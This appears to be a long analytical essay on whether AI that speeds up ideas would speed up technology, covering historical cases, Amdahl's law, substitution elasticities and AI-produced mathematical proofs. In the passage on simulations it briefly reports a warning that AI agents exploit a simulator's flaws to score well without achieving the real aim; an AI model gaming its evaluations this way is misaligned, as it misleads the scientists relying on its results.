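In 1979 the economists Mowery and Rosenberg published the best-known criticism of Hindsight and similar studies, *The influence of market demand upon innovation*. People were citing these studies as evidence that demand drives innovation, since so many advances had followed a stated need. Mowery and Rosenberg accepted that demand matters but objected, as Chidamber and Kon explain, that the studies had confused demand with the endless list of things people want. The objection is a good one, because armies wanted lighter and tougher radios in 1930 as much as in 1950, so that desire cannot explain why the transistor arrived in 1947.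 AcaWiki's summary of the article mentions two further faults: choosing cases by their outcome and leaving out basic research. Hindsight has both, since its teams started from weapons that the Pentagon had decided to develop and, according to its preface, did not examine the role of basic science.

The two studies disagree about which kind of research deserved the credit, but this matters less to the argument from Apollo than it seems to, because Premise 1 is about whether the science existed when the builders started. In the TRACES histories, about 85% of the non-mission research was complete ten years before the innovation, so even the study most favourable to science suggests that most of the basic knowledge came first. But 38% of the mission-oriented research was still to be done at that point. Apollo fits this pattern well, since it relied on old physics and involved a good deal of directed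 research along the way.

### The bomb, the transistor and fusion

Averages hide how much the wait between science and a working technology can vary.

| Technology | Basic knowledge | Working result | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Fission of uranium, December 1938 | First test, July 1945 | 6½ years |
| Transistor | Quantum theory of semiconductors, 1931 | First amplification, December 1947 | 16 years |
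| Fusion power | Fusion in a laboratory, 1934 | No power plant by the end of 2026 | More than 90 years |

**The atomic bomb** waited for science until the end of 1938. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome had bombarded uranium with neutrons in 1934 and almost certainly split some of it, but thought they had made heavier elements. In Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium, a much lighter element, in their bombarded uranium. Within weeks Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained that the nucleus had broken in two. Before that, no amount of government spending on weapons laboratories would have produced an atomic bomb, because nobody knew one could be built.

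Afterwards the work was mostly industrial. A uranium bomb needs the rare isotope uranium-235, which is chemically identical to ordinary uranium-238 and only about 1% lighter. The Oak Ridge factories that separated it and the Hanford reactors that made plutonium accounted for more than four-fifths of the Manhattan Project's roughly $2 billion cost.

The builders still ran into two physical effects in 1944 that they had not expected. Plutonium from reactors contained an isotope that frequently splits spontaneously. The planned weapon, which fired one piece of plutonium at another, would therefore have blown itself apart too early, so the Los Alamos laboratory dropped the design and turned to squeezing the plutonium with explosives. That September the first large reactor at Hanford started up and then shut itself down, because the reaction was producing xenon, a gas that absorbs neutrons. Engineers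 at DuPont, the company that built it, had included about 500 more fuel channels than the physicists asked for, as a precaution. Filling them added enough fuel to overcome the xenon, so the safety margin made up for what the physicists had not known.

The main idea behind **the transistor** came early. Julius Lilienfeld applied for a patent in 1925 on a solid amplifier in which an electric field would control the current, but there is no good evidence that he made one work. William Shockley tried a similar device at Bell Laboratories in 1945, and it failed. The next year, his colleague John Bardeen suggested that electrons trapped at the surface of the crystal were shielding the inside from the field. While studying these electrons, Bardeen and Walter Brattain pressed two gold contacts against a piece of germanium and got amplification.

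So the builders lacked a mechanism, and Shockley's failure helped them find it. Despite its 91% figure, the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering considered it "hardly likely" that people ignorant of wave mechanics could have invented the transistor. But Bardeen and Brattain also depended on engineering. Wartime radar needed good crystal detectors, and in developing them laboratories had learned to make unusually pure germanium and silicon. The first transistors were delicate, and after 1947 it took years of further work on purification and manufacture to make transistors cheap and reliable.

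**Fusion power** is the case that best fits the slogan that the science is known. Physicists in Cambridge fused nuclei of heavy hydrogen in 1934, and the first full-scale hydrogen bomb exploded in 1952. In 1955 the British engineer John Lawson worked out what a power plant would need. The hot gas, or plasma, must be dense enough (n), hot enough (T), and able to hold its heat for long enough (τ). For the easiest fuel, a mixture of deuterium and tritium, the usual modern form of the condition for a self-heating plasma is roughly

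n × T × τ ≥ 3 × 10²¹ keV·s/m³

At 170 million °C (about 15 keV) and a density of 10²⁰ particles per cubic metre, the plasma has to hold its heat for about two seconds. Turbulence carried heat out of the early machines far faster than their designers had hoped, and nobody could calculate it from first principles. In 1982 a German team found by accident that a plasma heated strongly enough can switch to a state that holds its heat about twice as long. ITER, the large international machine under construction in France, depends on this state. So for decades fusion researchers understood the reaction thoroughly but didn't know enough about the plasma.

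By the end of 2026 no fusion plant was supplying electricity to a grid. In 2022 the National Ignition Facility, an American laser laboratory, delivered 2.05 megajoules of laser light to a pellet and got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy, and it has since done better. But the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid for that shot. The European machine JET, which held its plasma with magnets, produced 16 megawatts of fusion power in 1997 from 24 megawatts of heating. ITER is designed to produce 500 megawatts from 50 megawatts of heating, but under the schedule announced in 2024 it will not run on deuterium and tritium until 2039. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an American company, is building a much smaller machine called SPARC and has aimed to start it in 2027.

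SPARC can be small because of a discovery outside fusion research. In 1986 and 1987 physicists found ceramics that carry current without resistance at unexpectedly high temperatures, and after decades of work manufacturers learned to make them into long tapes. Magnets wound from this tape reach much higher fields. If the plasma pressure rises in proportion to the magnetic pressure, fusion power per cubic metre grows with the fourth power of the field. On that assumption, SPARC's design field of 12.2 tesla would give about 28 times as much power per cubic metre as ITER's 5.3 tesla. An engineering problem that decades of funding had not solved became easier partly because of an unplanned discovery about materials.

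Much of what remains is engineering, but it includes measurements that no one has been able to make. Fast neutrons from the reaction will damage the walls, and no existing neutron source is intense enough to show how the candidate steels will age in a power plant. Tritium is scarce. A plant that produced a gigawatt of fusion power all year would burn about 55 kilograms of it, more than the world's civilian stock. The plant would have to breed its own from lithium, which nobody has done anywhere near the necessary scale.

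Knowing the physics behind a technology is very little help in predicting how long the remaining work will take. Physicists knew the basic reactions for both the atomic bomb and fusion power before the large programmes began, but the bomb took less than seven years and fusion power has taken several generations.

### Scarcer ideas or costlier engineering?

Economists have approached the question from another direction, by measuring how much progress each researcher produces. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, define research productivity as

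research productivity = growth rate of the technology ÷ effective number of researchers

Bloom and colleagues' best-known example is Moore's law, the trend for the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years. Keeping up that pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Asterisk, a magazine, puts the decline in research productivity at about 7% a year between 1971 and 2014. It also reports their finding that American crop yields kept growing by about 1.5% a year while research on them grew between sixfold and 24-fold. Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern everywhere they looked and concluded that ideas are getting harder to find.

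The number does not show whether ideas or engineering became the problem, because the economists count researchers by dividing spending on research and development by the wage of a skilled worker. If a test that used to cost one engineer's salary now costs ten, the "effective number of researchers" rises tenfold even if the laboratory has not hired anyone.

The history of chips suggests that much of the increase was of this kind. To print smaller transistors, manufacturers needed light of a shorter wavelength, and a Japanese group showed in 1986 that extreme ultraviolet light could print a pattern. Factories did not use it in volume until 2019, because engineers first had to build a machine that hits 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second with a laser and collects the light with nearly perfect mirrors, all in a vacuum. That took thousands of smaller ideas and some new measurements, but the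 main idea was by then more than thirty years old. The difficulty of sustaining Moore's law came more from the cost of engineering than from a shortage of ideas.

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) covers the whole American economy and uses patents as a more direct measure of ideas. Over 45 years, the number of patents per unit of research spending rose. Firms that patented more still became more productive, by about as much as before. The part of firms' growth that patents do not explain declined. Asterisk reports that breakthrough patents, which differ from earlier patents but resemble later ones, tripled per dollar after 1977. It attributes the decline in growth to markets in which better firms no longer win customers from worse ones.

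This supports the general claim that something other than a shortage of ideas holds progress back, though here the obstacle is commerce rather than engineering. But patents are a weak measure, because companies also file them to deter lawsuits and bargain with rivals. Asterisk itself notes that the average patent now adds less to a company's share price, which could mean that markets have become worse at rewarding invention or that the inventions are worth less.

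For chips, cheap AI researchers could quite easily make up for an 18-fold rise in effort if most of the cost of developing the next generation is skilled thinking, but not if most of it is test wafers and machine time.

### A test for missing knowledge

A fairly good test of whether a technology is waiting for science or engineering is whether unlimited money and skilled builders could produce it without new knowledge of nature. In 1937, they could not have produced an atomic bomb. By 1941, they very nearly could have, because physicists had since measured how many neutrons each fission releases and found that plutonium splits too.

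Taken literally, the test is too strict. Apollo would fail it, because the builders of the F-1 engine learned a great deal about burning fuel that nobody had known. A more useful version gives builders about a decade to learn what they can by making and testing versions of the technology itself. Knowledge then counts as missing only if no planned series of tests could reliably produce it.

Whether a technology waited for science or for engineering also depends on exactly how the goal is defined. In the 1970s, engineers at Los Alamos studied a power station that would explode small hydrogen bombs in an underground cavern and run turbines on the heat. With unlimited money it might well have worked, so in a sense engineers have been able to deliver fusion power for fifty years. But people want fusion power that is safe and cheap. Mark Mills makes a similar point about Apollo in *Making Technological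 Miracles* (The New Atlantis). Landing a few people on the Moon a few times, almost regardless of cost, is a different kind of problem from replacing the world's energy supply, which Mills compares to putting everybody on the Moon permanently.

A treatment that stops Alzheimer's disease is waiting for science rather than engineering, because nobody knows for certain which process to interrupt, or when. Doctors have known since 1906 that patients' brains contain abnormal clumps of protein, and for thirty years the leading theory has been that one of these proteins, amyloid, starts the damage. Drug makers have built molecules that remove amyloid or stop it forming. These work as designed on the protein, but several had no effect on patients' decline. Lecanemab, an antibody that does help, slowed the decline by 27% over 18 months in its main trial.

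The gap is wider for ageing. "The Hallmarks of Aging", an influential 2013 review, listed nine features of ageing, such as damaged DNA and worn-out stem cells. The list was extended to twelve a decade later, but it does not show which changes drive the others. The drug rapamycin lengthens the lives of mice, but no treatment has yet been shown to make people live longer by slowing ageing itself. Even with unlimited money to test every promising drug at once, the trials would take decades unless scientists found an early measurement that reliably predicts a longer life. They do not yet know of one.

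High-temperature superconductors are a mixed case. Physicists explained ordinary superconductors in 1957 but still do not agree on why the ceramics discovered in 1986 work. By 1993 the best of these worked at about −140°C at normal pressure. Engineers can make excellent magnets from them without the theory, as SPARC's designers have done, so a product that uses the known materials passes the test. A wire that superconducts at room temperature fails it, because although builders could make and measure millions of compounds, there are far more possible compounds than anyone could try, and no accepted theory shows where to look or whether such a material exists.

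Solar power is an example of the opposite error, mistaking an engineering limit for a scientific one. Since 2017, the prices of solar panels and battery packs have both fallen by more than half, through larger factories, thinner materials and many small improvements to known designs. Mills had argued that year that a real change in energy would need new science, because solar cells were nearing their physical efficiency limit, about 34% for an ordinary cell, and mass production could bring few further gains. The efficiency limit is real, but no law of physics keeps the price of a panel anywhere near its 2017 level.

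Premise 2 therefore holds for solar power and crewed flight beyond the Moon, and largely for fusion, but not for much of medicine or for materials that no theory can yet help anyone find. In those areas of medicine and materials, the argument from Apollo gives no reason to discount AI that produces knowledge, because the builders are short of knowledge. But most of the missing knowledge has to come from experiments.

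Experts who apply the test in advance can easily get it wrong. At least three of the weapons Hindsight studied, the Bullpup missile, the C-141 and Lance, went into development after someone had assured the Pentagon that the necessary knowledge already existed, but the records of events showed that it did not. Lance had 41% of its events after development had started, and Minuteman II had 60%. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering explains that design engineers judge a proposal by their experience or extrapolate from it, and that they have to extrapolate more when the system is more advanced. An Apollo-scale leap is by definition far beyond existing practice, so a promise that its science is already known deserves less trust than the same promise about an improved howitzer.

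## How a slow step limits the whole

Duraisamy and Blekhman both argue that faster ideas would change little when the science behind a technology is known and building and testing take up most of the time. They base this on Amdahl's law, which comes from computer design. Their arithmetic is right, but it describes a project in which AI speeds up some steps and changes nothing else.

### Amdahl's law

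Call the time a project takes now 1, and let f be the share of that time that AI can speed up. The rest, 1 − f, takes as long as before. If AI does its share S times faster, that share takes f/S, and the whole project takes 1 − f + f/S. Dividing the old time by the new one gives

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/S)

As S grows, f/S shrinks towards zero, so the speed-up cannot exceed 1/(1 − f). In Duraisamy's main example, AI does 40% of the work 90 times faster. The project then takes 0.6 + 0.4/90, or about 0.604, of its original time, so it runs 1.65 times as fast. An infinitely fast AI would raise that only to 1.67.

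| Case | Share AI can speed up | How much faster | Whole project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical project (Blekhman) | 5% | 100 times | 1.05 times |
| Commercial aviation (Duraisamy) | 30% | No limit | 1.43 times |
| General example (Duraisamy) | 40% | 90 times | 1.65 times |
| Pure mathematics (Duraisamy) | 90% | No limit | 10 times |

These shares are guesses. Duraisamy qualifies the figure for aviation with "perhaps" and the one for mathematics with "maybe", and Blekhman's 5% follows an "if". When the share is small, a wrong guess has little effect on the ceiling for the overall speedup. If AI could speed up 20% to 40% of the work in aviation, the ceiling would be between 1.25 and 1.67, so a tenfold gain would still be out of reach. For mathematics, a range of 80% to 95% gives a ceiling between 5 and 20.

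The examples also assume that AI doesn't speed up the slow part. If AI makes 40% of the work a hundred times faster and the other 60% five times faster, the project runs eight times as fast, compared with 1.66 times if the slow part stays the same. So a modest gain in engineering may matter more than a huge gain in science.

In a laboratory that works on many projects at once, speeding up any step other than the slowest may not increase output. If alloys are already waiting for a furnace, faster software only lengthens the queue. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect this to become common as the cost of a new hypothesis approaches zero and the backlog moves to the laboratory bench.

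### Choosing better tests

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed amount of work. This fits a computer program, which has to carry out the same steps however fast each one runs, but a research project may not need all of its steps. For example, a better theory could have made many of Project First's 2,000 test firings unnecessary.

A laboratory that can test ten ideas a month, of which 10% succeed, makes one discovery a month. If AI picks better ideas and the success rate rises to 20%, the laboratory makes two, even though its tests are no faster. Better selection could increase its discoveries at most tenfold, when every test succeeds. A laboratory with a 1% success rate could gain up to a hundredfold, so better selection can help most where experiments fail most often.

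DeBardeleben describes a search for a material that can survive an extreme environment. AI agents propose 10,000 compositions and use simulations to cut them to 40. The programme chooses six to make, and only two fit the instrument schedule. If ten of the original 10,000 would have worked, two picked at random would include a success about once in 500 campaigns. If the simulations were good enough to keep four of those ten among the 40, two picked at random from the 40 would include a success about once in five campaigns, still with only two measurements per campaign.

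The gain depends on how well the early ranking predicts success in the real test, and there is little evidence on that yet. DeBardeleben cites a benchmark in which a score based on a model's confidence ranked hypotheses better than a language model asked to judge them, but neither was reliable, and the benchmark used only hypotheses that scientists had already published. A commenter on Blekhman's essay makes a similar complaint about Robin, a system that proposed a treatment for a common cause of blindness. Its developers compared its rankings with experts' preferences and checked them for consistency, but that does not show whether high-ranked candidates do better in the laboratory. The commenter suggests also testing two or three low-ranked candidates each time, which would cost little and would show whether the top-ranked ones do better.

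A rising success rate can also mislead. According to DeBardeleben, one group found that its specially trained models produced hypotheses an AI judge rated as more feasible but less novel. A laboratory could double its success rate by testing only safe ideas. All the candidates may also rest on the same mistaken assumption, so DeBardeleben would reserve some facility time for experiments that could overturn it. Many of those experiments would fail but still be worth doing.

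Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, make selection part of a model of scientific productivity:

productivity = question generation × idea generation × experimental design × testing

For a drug, the question might be how to block a faulty protein. The idea is a family of small molecules that could do it, the design is a particular molecule, and the test shows whether it binds. Each stage is a search through a huge number of combinations. Thirty existing ideas can combine in more than a billion ways. AI helps with the search, while people use their judgement to narrow it to a promising region and decide when a candidate is good enough. Agrawal and colleagues assume that this judgement will remain hard for AI for about ten years, though they allow that it may not.

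If AI doubled productivity in the first three stages of this model and did nothing for testing, science would become eight times as productive. Amdahl's law would give a much smaller gain because it adds up the time each stage takes, whereas this model multiplies the chances of success at each stage. AI that only delivers the same candidates sooner soon reaches the limit in Amdahl's law. Productivity can rise much further if AI makes each candidate more likely to pass the next stage, until nearly all of them pass. Agrawal and colleagues still expect slow experiments and clinical trials to hold back overall output, perhaps for a long time.

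### How far ideas can replace experiments

Economists have a general measure of how well more of one input makes up for a shortage of another, the elasticity of substitution, written σ. In the usual formula, research output Y depends on the quantity of ideas I and the quantity of experiments E:

Y = [a × I^r + (1 − a) × E^r]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

Here a is the weight on ideas. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes Y = I^a × E^(1 − a).

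In this example, ideas and experiments have equal weight and both start at 1. If ideas become 100 times cheaper and the laboratory spends as much on them as before, I rises to 100. With σ = 0.5, r is −1, so Y = 1/(0.5/100 + 0.5), or about 1.98. With σ = 1, Y is the square root of 100, which is 10.

| Elasticity σ | Output with 100 times the ideas | Output with unlimited ideas |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
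| 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 3.7 | 5 |
| 1 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 30 | No limit |

The row for 0.5 is Amdahl's law with half the work sped up. Whenever σ is below 1, output has a ceiling, no matter how many ideas there are. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls the steps that limit output "weak links". Computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Jones still thinks AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era, as quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026).

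Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the idea to the whole economy. If machines did some tasks with infinite productivity, and those tasks now account for a share s of spending, output would rise by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of American output, so if the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise output by only about 2%. If AI made cognitive work worth a third of the economy infinitely productive, output would rise by half. That result is very sensitive to σ. At 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, output rises by less than a fifth, while at 0.75 it more than triples.

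So the value of σ for research matters a great deal, and nobody knows it. The best evidence for a figure near 0.5 is a 2019 study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones (not the economist Charles Jones), which Benjamin Jones cites in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). The study covered hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found a value of about 0.5 in the median field. But it measured how well one researcher on a team can make up for another, which may be a poor guide to whether reasoning can make up for a missing experiment.

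Benjamin Jones also argues from experience. A computer does in a minute a calculation that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced nearly that fast. This is good evidence of bottlenecks but weaker evidence about σ, because even at σ = 1, making such calculations a million times faster would only double output if they had a weight of 5% in research.

Jones and Tonetti cite estimates of 0.3 to 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily machines and workers replace each other across the economy. They also point out that computers' share of income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power became far more abundant. If σ were above 1, that share should have grown. These figures mostly concern the production of goods and services, and research may be different.

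Support for σ = 1 is even weaker. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which predicts very rapid technological progress, assumes that value. It gives thinking a weight of 0.7 because about 70% of American research and development spending goes on labour. A hundred times as much thinking would then produce about 25 times as much research effort. Benjamin Jones uses a similar labour share, about two-thirds, but in his first calculation AI improves only what machines already do, and human work remains the bottleneck. The paper and Jones therefore disagree mainly about how much of researchers' paid work AI can take over. Salary data doesn't show how much that is, because the same salary covers both planning an experiment and cleaning the apparatus.

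Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ directly in AI research, where the experiments are training runs on computers. They checked whether four AI companies used more computing per employee as it became cheaper relative to wages. The companies did, and the estimate of σ was 2.58, which means that researchers and computing can easily replace each other. But experiments on the newest models need more computing every year. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for that, the estimate fell to about zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

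Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations, and assumed that every company always spent a third as much computing on research as on training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much computing on experiments as on final training runs in 2024. The ratio would not matter if it had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, still call the evidence inconclusive. If economists cannot tell whether the right figure is 0 or 2.58 in the industry that people watch most closely, a confident figure for metallurgy or medicine deserves little trust.

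A laboratory can also use the money it saves on ideas to run more experiments. In the example with equal weights and σ = 0.5, this raises the gain from 2 times to 3.3 times. Benjamin Jones includes this effect in a calculation where AI becomes infinitely productive at the third of research spending that does not go on labour. Amdahl's law gives a gain of 1.5 times, and spending the savings on the remaining work multiplies it by 1.5 again, to 2.25. If AI can do only half of that third, because the rest is telescopes, buildings and materials, the gain is 1.44 times. The extra money can buy more furnaces and mice, but it cannot shorten the time a mouse takes to age.

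### When the shares change

All these calculations assume that the set of tasks AI can do is fixed. Duraisamy admits that the proportions might change once AI becomes capable enough, and Benjamin Jones finds that the share of research AI can do matters more than how intelligent it is. With σ = 0.5, research cannot become ten times faster, however intelligent AI is, until AI takes over about half of what human researchers now do. If AI took over 60%, machines would need to be 100 times as productive as they are today to reach that speed. If it took over 80%, they would need to be ten times as productive.

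Jones and Tonetti find the same pattern in the past. If American businesses had kept improving their machines after 1950 but never given them new tasks, at least 87% of the growth in productivity up to 2023 would have disappeared. This figure is rough, since it falls to 57% with a lower σ and relies on ChatGPT's estimates of which tasks had been automated, a method Jones and Tonetti call "heroic". But even the lower figure suggests that a forecast with fixed shares leaves out the main way automation has raised output.

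*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research with a share of tasks that only people can do, which shrinks as AI improves. Small reductions matter most when that share is already small. Under Amdahl's law, cutting it from 10% to 5% doubles the maximum speedup from 10x to 20x.

Mathematics has moved fastest in this direction because computers can often both find and check proofs. According to DeBardeleben, OpenAI gave about 4,000 open problems to an unreleased model and published 372 groups of results in October 2026. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. Many of the proofs already come with a version that software can check. The slow steps are now reviewing and correcting the results and absorbing them into the rest of mathematics.

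Physical work can change too, if someone sets out to change it. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that Jones and Tonetti's model assumes new ideas improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas companies have strong reasons to work on whatever is holding them up. NASA did this when it made an all-out effort to fix the F-1's instability. Blekhman gives the recent example of Capable, a San Francisco company that says it can go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. It did this by building its own animal facility, getting its protocols approved in advance and keeping veterinarians on standby. Blekhman reasonably takes this as evidence that the speed did not come from AI, but it also shows that laboratory delays can shrink once fast design makes it worth paying to remove them.

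Directed effort does not always work. Tomašev and colleagues compare the cost of reading a human genome, which fell by several orders of magnitude, with the inflation-adjusted cost of developing an approved drug, which roughly doubled every nine years despite better computational design. Engineers could improve the sequencing machines, but clinical trials need volunteers, staff and time.

When effort improves only one of two necessary parts, the gains soon run out. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. In their example, an AI system splits its computing between two processes, only one of which AI can improve. If the split starts out equal, the system's efficiency can at most double. Progress then stalls until AI starts to improve the other process too.

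### The scarcity inversion

DeBardeleben's scarcity inversion is the most general version of the claim that something slow will remain. In this scenario, selection, physical access, validation and institutional authority would still be scarce. Reasoning would still use energy and hardware, but one more hypothesis would cost almost nothing compared with the experiment needed to test it.

DeBardeleben responds to the objection that capable agents would also make selection and validation easier. A model cannot use a measurement nobody has made, DeBardeleben argues, and authority has to come from an institution.

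The reply is correct, but it supports only part of the list. Selection is mostly work a scientist does at a computer. If AI does such work better than people, as DeBardeleben supposes, choosing the most informative experiment should become quick too. People would still have to decide which goals matter, but that takes far less time than sorting through thousands of candidates. Validation is also partly reasoning. Agents can check code, look for errors and compare explanations, though they cannot supply the data. The remaining limits are physical access and authority.

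Physical access matters less if a project needs fewer measurements, and calculation can sometimes replace a measurement. DeBardeleben accepts that a good simulation can rule out many candidates, provided that real data show where to trust it. Tomašev and colleagues are more cautious, warning that AI agents are good at exploiting a simulator's flaws to score well without achieving the real aim. They would use simulations to filter candidates and still test the candidates that pass. Old records are also limited, because they can show that two things occur together but usually not that one causes the other.

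Better reasoning can also lead scientists to make a measurement sooner. Fermi's group missed fission in 1934, and nobody found the evidence until the end of 1938. Reasoning alone could not have proved that the nucleus had split, but someone who took the possibility seriously in 1934 could have tested for lighter elements. That single chemical test might have revealed fission four years earlier.

Engineers can sometimes do without the measurement. Apollo's lunar lander had footpads wide enough for an unknown surface, and spare fuel channels let the Hanford reactor overcome an effect nobody had foreseen. Both solutions added weight or expense. An AI that could quickly work through thousands of designs might find lighter or cheaper solutions, and so reduce how much builders need to know before they start.

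DeBardeleben's reply is strongest where a single test is slow and nothing can replace it. In the 18-month trial of the Alzheimer's drug lecanemab, no amount of reasoning would have made the benefit appear sooner. Reasoning might have helped more at an earlier stage, because an AI that predicted which other amyloid drugs would fail would have saved years without shortening any trial. But that prediction would have required a better understanding of what causes the disease than anyone had.

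## How much AI has speeded up discovery

Premise 4 is that AI speeds up ideas far more than it speeds up engineering, testing and building. The part about ideas is easier to judge if we separate faster tasks (such as reading and coding), new hypotheses, and discoveries that hold up when checked. A laboratory can finish its tasks sooner and produce more hypotheses without discovering anything more. In mathematics, AI produced a great many confirmed discoveries in 2026. In biology, it clearly saves time and supplies good hypotheses, but there is much less evidence of additional discoveries.

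### Proofs at machine speed

Bernhard Riemann posed his hypothesis in 1859, and it became the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. It concerns the zeros of the zeta function, the inputs at which the function equals zero. These zeros control how far the number of primes departs from a smooth formula. If no zero has a real part greater than θ, the formula's error for primes up to x is at most roughly x^θ, ignoring a logarithmic factor. Riemann's hypothesis amounts to θ = 1/2, the smallest possible value. There are about 1.8 × 10²² primes below 10²⁴, and with θ = 1/2 the formula's error would be at most roughly 10¹².

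In August 2026 Anthropic set its AI model, Claude, to work on the hypothesis. Claude failed, but *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (Anthropic, 2026) describes its progress on a related problem. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the zeros lie where Riemann expected, and Claude raised that to 67.2%. In October an OpenAI model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8, the first fixed limit below 1. In the example above, that limit allows an error of about 10²¹, a billion times larger than the hypothesis would allow. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis.

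Alpöge and Claude both contributed ideas, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. They started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of an analogous statement in an easier setting. Stepanov's method relied on a tool from calculus that fails for whole numbers. Alpöge replaced this tool with a sequence of transformations, and Claude determined how long the sequence had to be. Alpöge credits Claude with the crucial steps, writes that near the end it "far outpaced me", and admits he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out.

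Hardly anyone expected this so soon. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The hypothesis is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a million-dollar prize. Experienced forecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the seven by the end of the year.

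OpenAI's October release is better evidence of a general change because it covers so many problems. It contained 722 manuscripts in 372 families of results. A family can contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Most of the results came from one fixed procedure. The work on the zeta function was an exception, and people edited that manuscript to make it readable. Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI*, counts solutions to 90 problems on a list of the top 500 in mathematics.

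If each family counts as one solved problem, OpenAI's model solved about 9% of the roughly 4,000 problems it attempted. Each success took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. If the failures took as long, the total was about 32 hours of thinking time per solved problem. That is still very little time for a question that specialists had left open, sometimes for decades.

By late 2026 AI was settling questions that experts had not been able to settle, but in 2025 similar systems did much less. Javier Gómez-Serrano and other mathematicians tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that repeatedly rewrites and scores computer programs, on 67 problems. It slightly improved the best known result on 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. Gómez-Serrano says in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that an expert might have obtained any one of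 these results with a few months' work.

### Why exact checking matters

The degree–diameter problem shows how a computational loop can run so fast. The problem is to find the largest network in which each point has at most d links and is within k steps of every other point. With d = 3 and k = 2, a point has at most three neighbours, and each of those has at most two more, so the network cannot have more than 1 + 3 + 6 = 10 points. A network with ten points exists, which settles that case. For most larger values, the largest known network is well below the limit, and nobody knows how much larger it could be.

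Finding a bigger network is hard because there are so many ways to arrange the links, but a program can check one easily and conclusively by counting the links at each point and measuring the shortest route between every pair. A public table lists the records for 126 combinations of d and k. DeBardeleben counts 192 replacements in 2026 up to 7 October, in 80 of the 126 cells. This is an average of 2.4 for each cell that changed, so many of the new records were soon replaced too. The increase coincided with the arrival of AI tools, but the table's history is incomplete, and DeBardeleben does not claim that AI caused the increase.

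Cheap checking lets a searcher succeed by failing very often. If a candidate costs g to produce and c to check, and a share p of candidates pass, each success costs on average

(g + c) / p

Suppose that one candidate in a thousand is right and that each costs a dollar to produce. If checking a candidate costs ten cents, each success costs $1,100. If checking requires a $2,000 laboratory test, each success costs about $2 million, and making the candidates free would save only 0.05% of that. A thousandfold fall in the cost of ideas can therefore transform a field where checks are cheap, such as mathematics, but hardly affect one where each test is expensive, unless AI also raises the share of candidates that pass.

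Mathematical proofs also used to take a lot of work to check. When Thomas Hales submitted a computer-assisted proof about the densest way to stack spheres in 1998, the referees worked on it for years and would only say they were 99% certain. Hales then led a project, which ended in 2014, to write the proof in a form that software could verify. Mathematicians now often write such proofs in Lean, a programming language whose checker accepts a step only if it follows from the rules of logic. An AI agent with access to Lean can find out at once that a step has failed and try another.

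Alpöge published the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis only as 17 million lines of Lean code. Mathematicians finished checking it in a day, though Hindustan Times had expected the checks to take weeks. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code. Two separate tools confirmed that it proved the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, which experts had already vetted. Several checkers, written independently in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have been mathematically proved unable to accept a false proof. One checker took less than 28 minutes (Sutherland, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

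People still had to make sure that the code stated the right problem. Lean can check that an argument proves the claim in a file, but not that the claim matches the original problem. This was easy for the Riemann hypothesis because its statement was already in the library. An expert may first have to translate a new or obscure conjecture into Lean, and a mistake in the translation would lead to a valid proof of a different claim.

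Proofs that haven't been formally checked can still contain errors. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after its release because of a sign error, and has revised fourteen others. About 42% of the main results had Lean versions, but the three withdrawn manuscripts did not. Human mathematicians make such errors too, but a proof can take them a year, while OpenAI's release gave referees hundreds to read at once.

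### Reading the proofs

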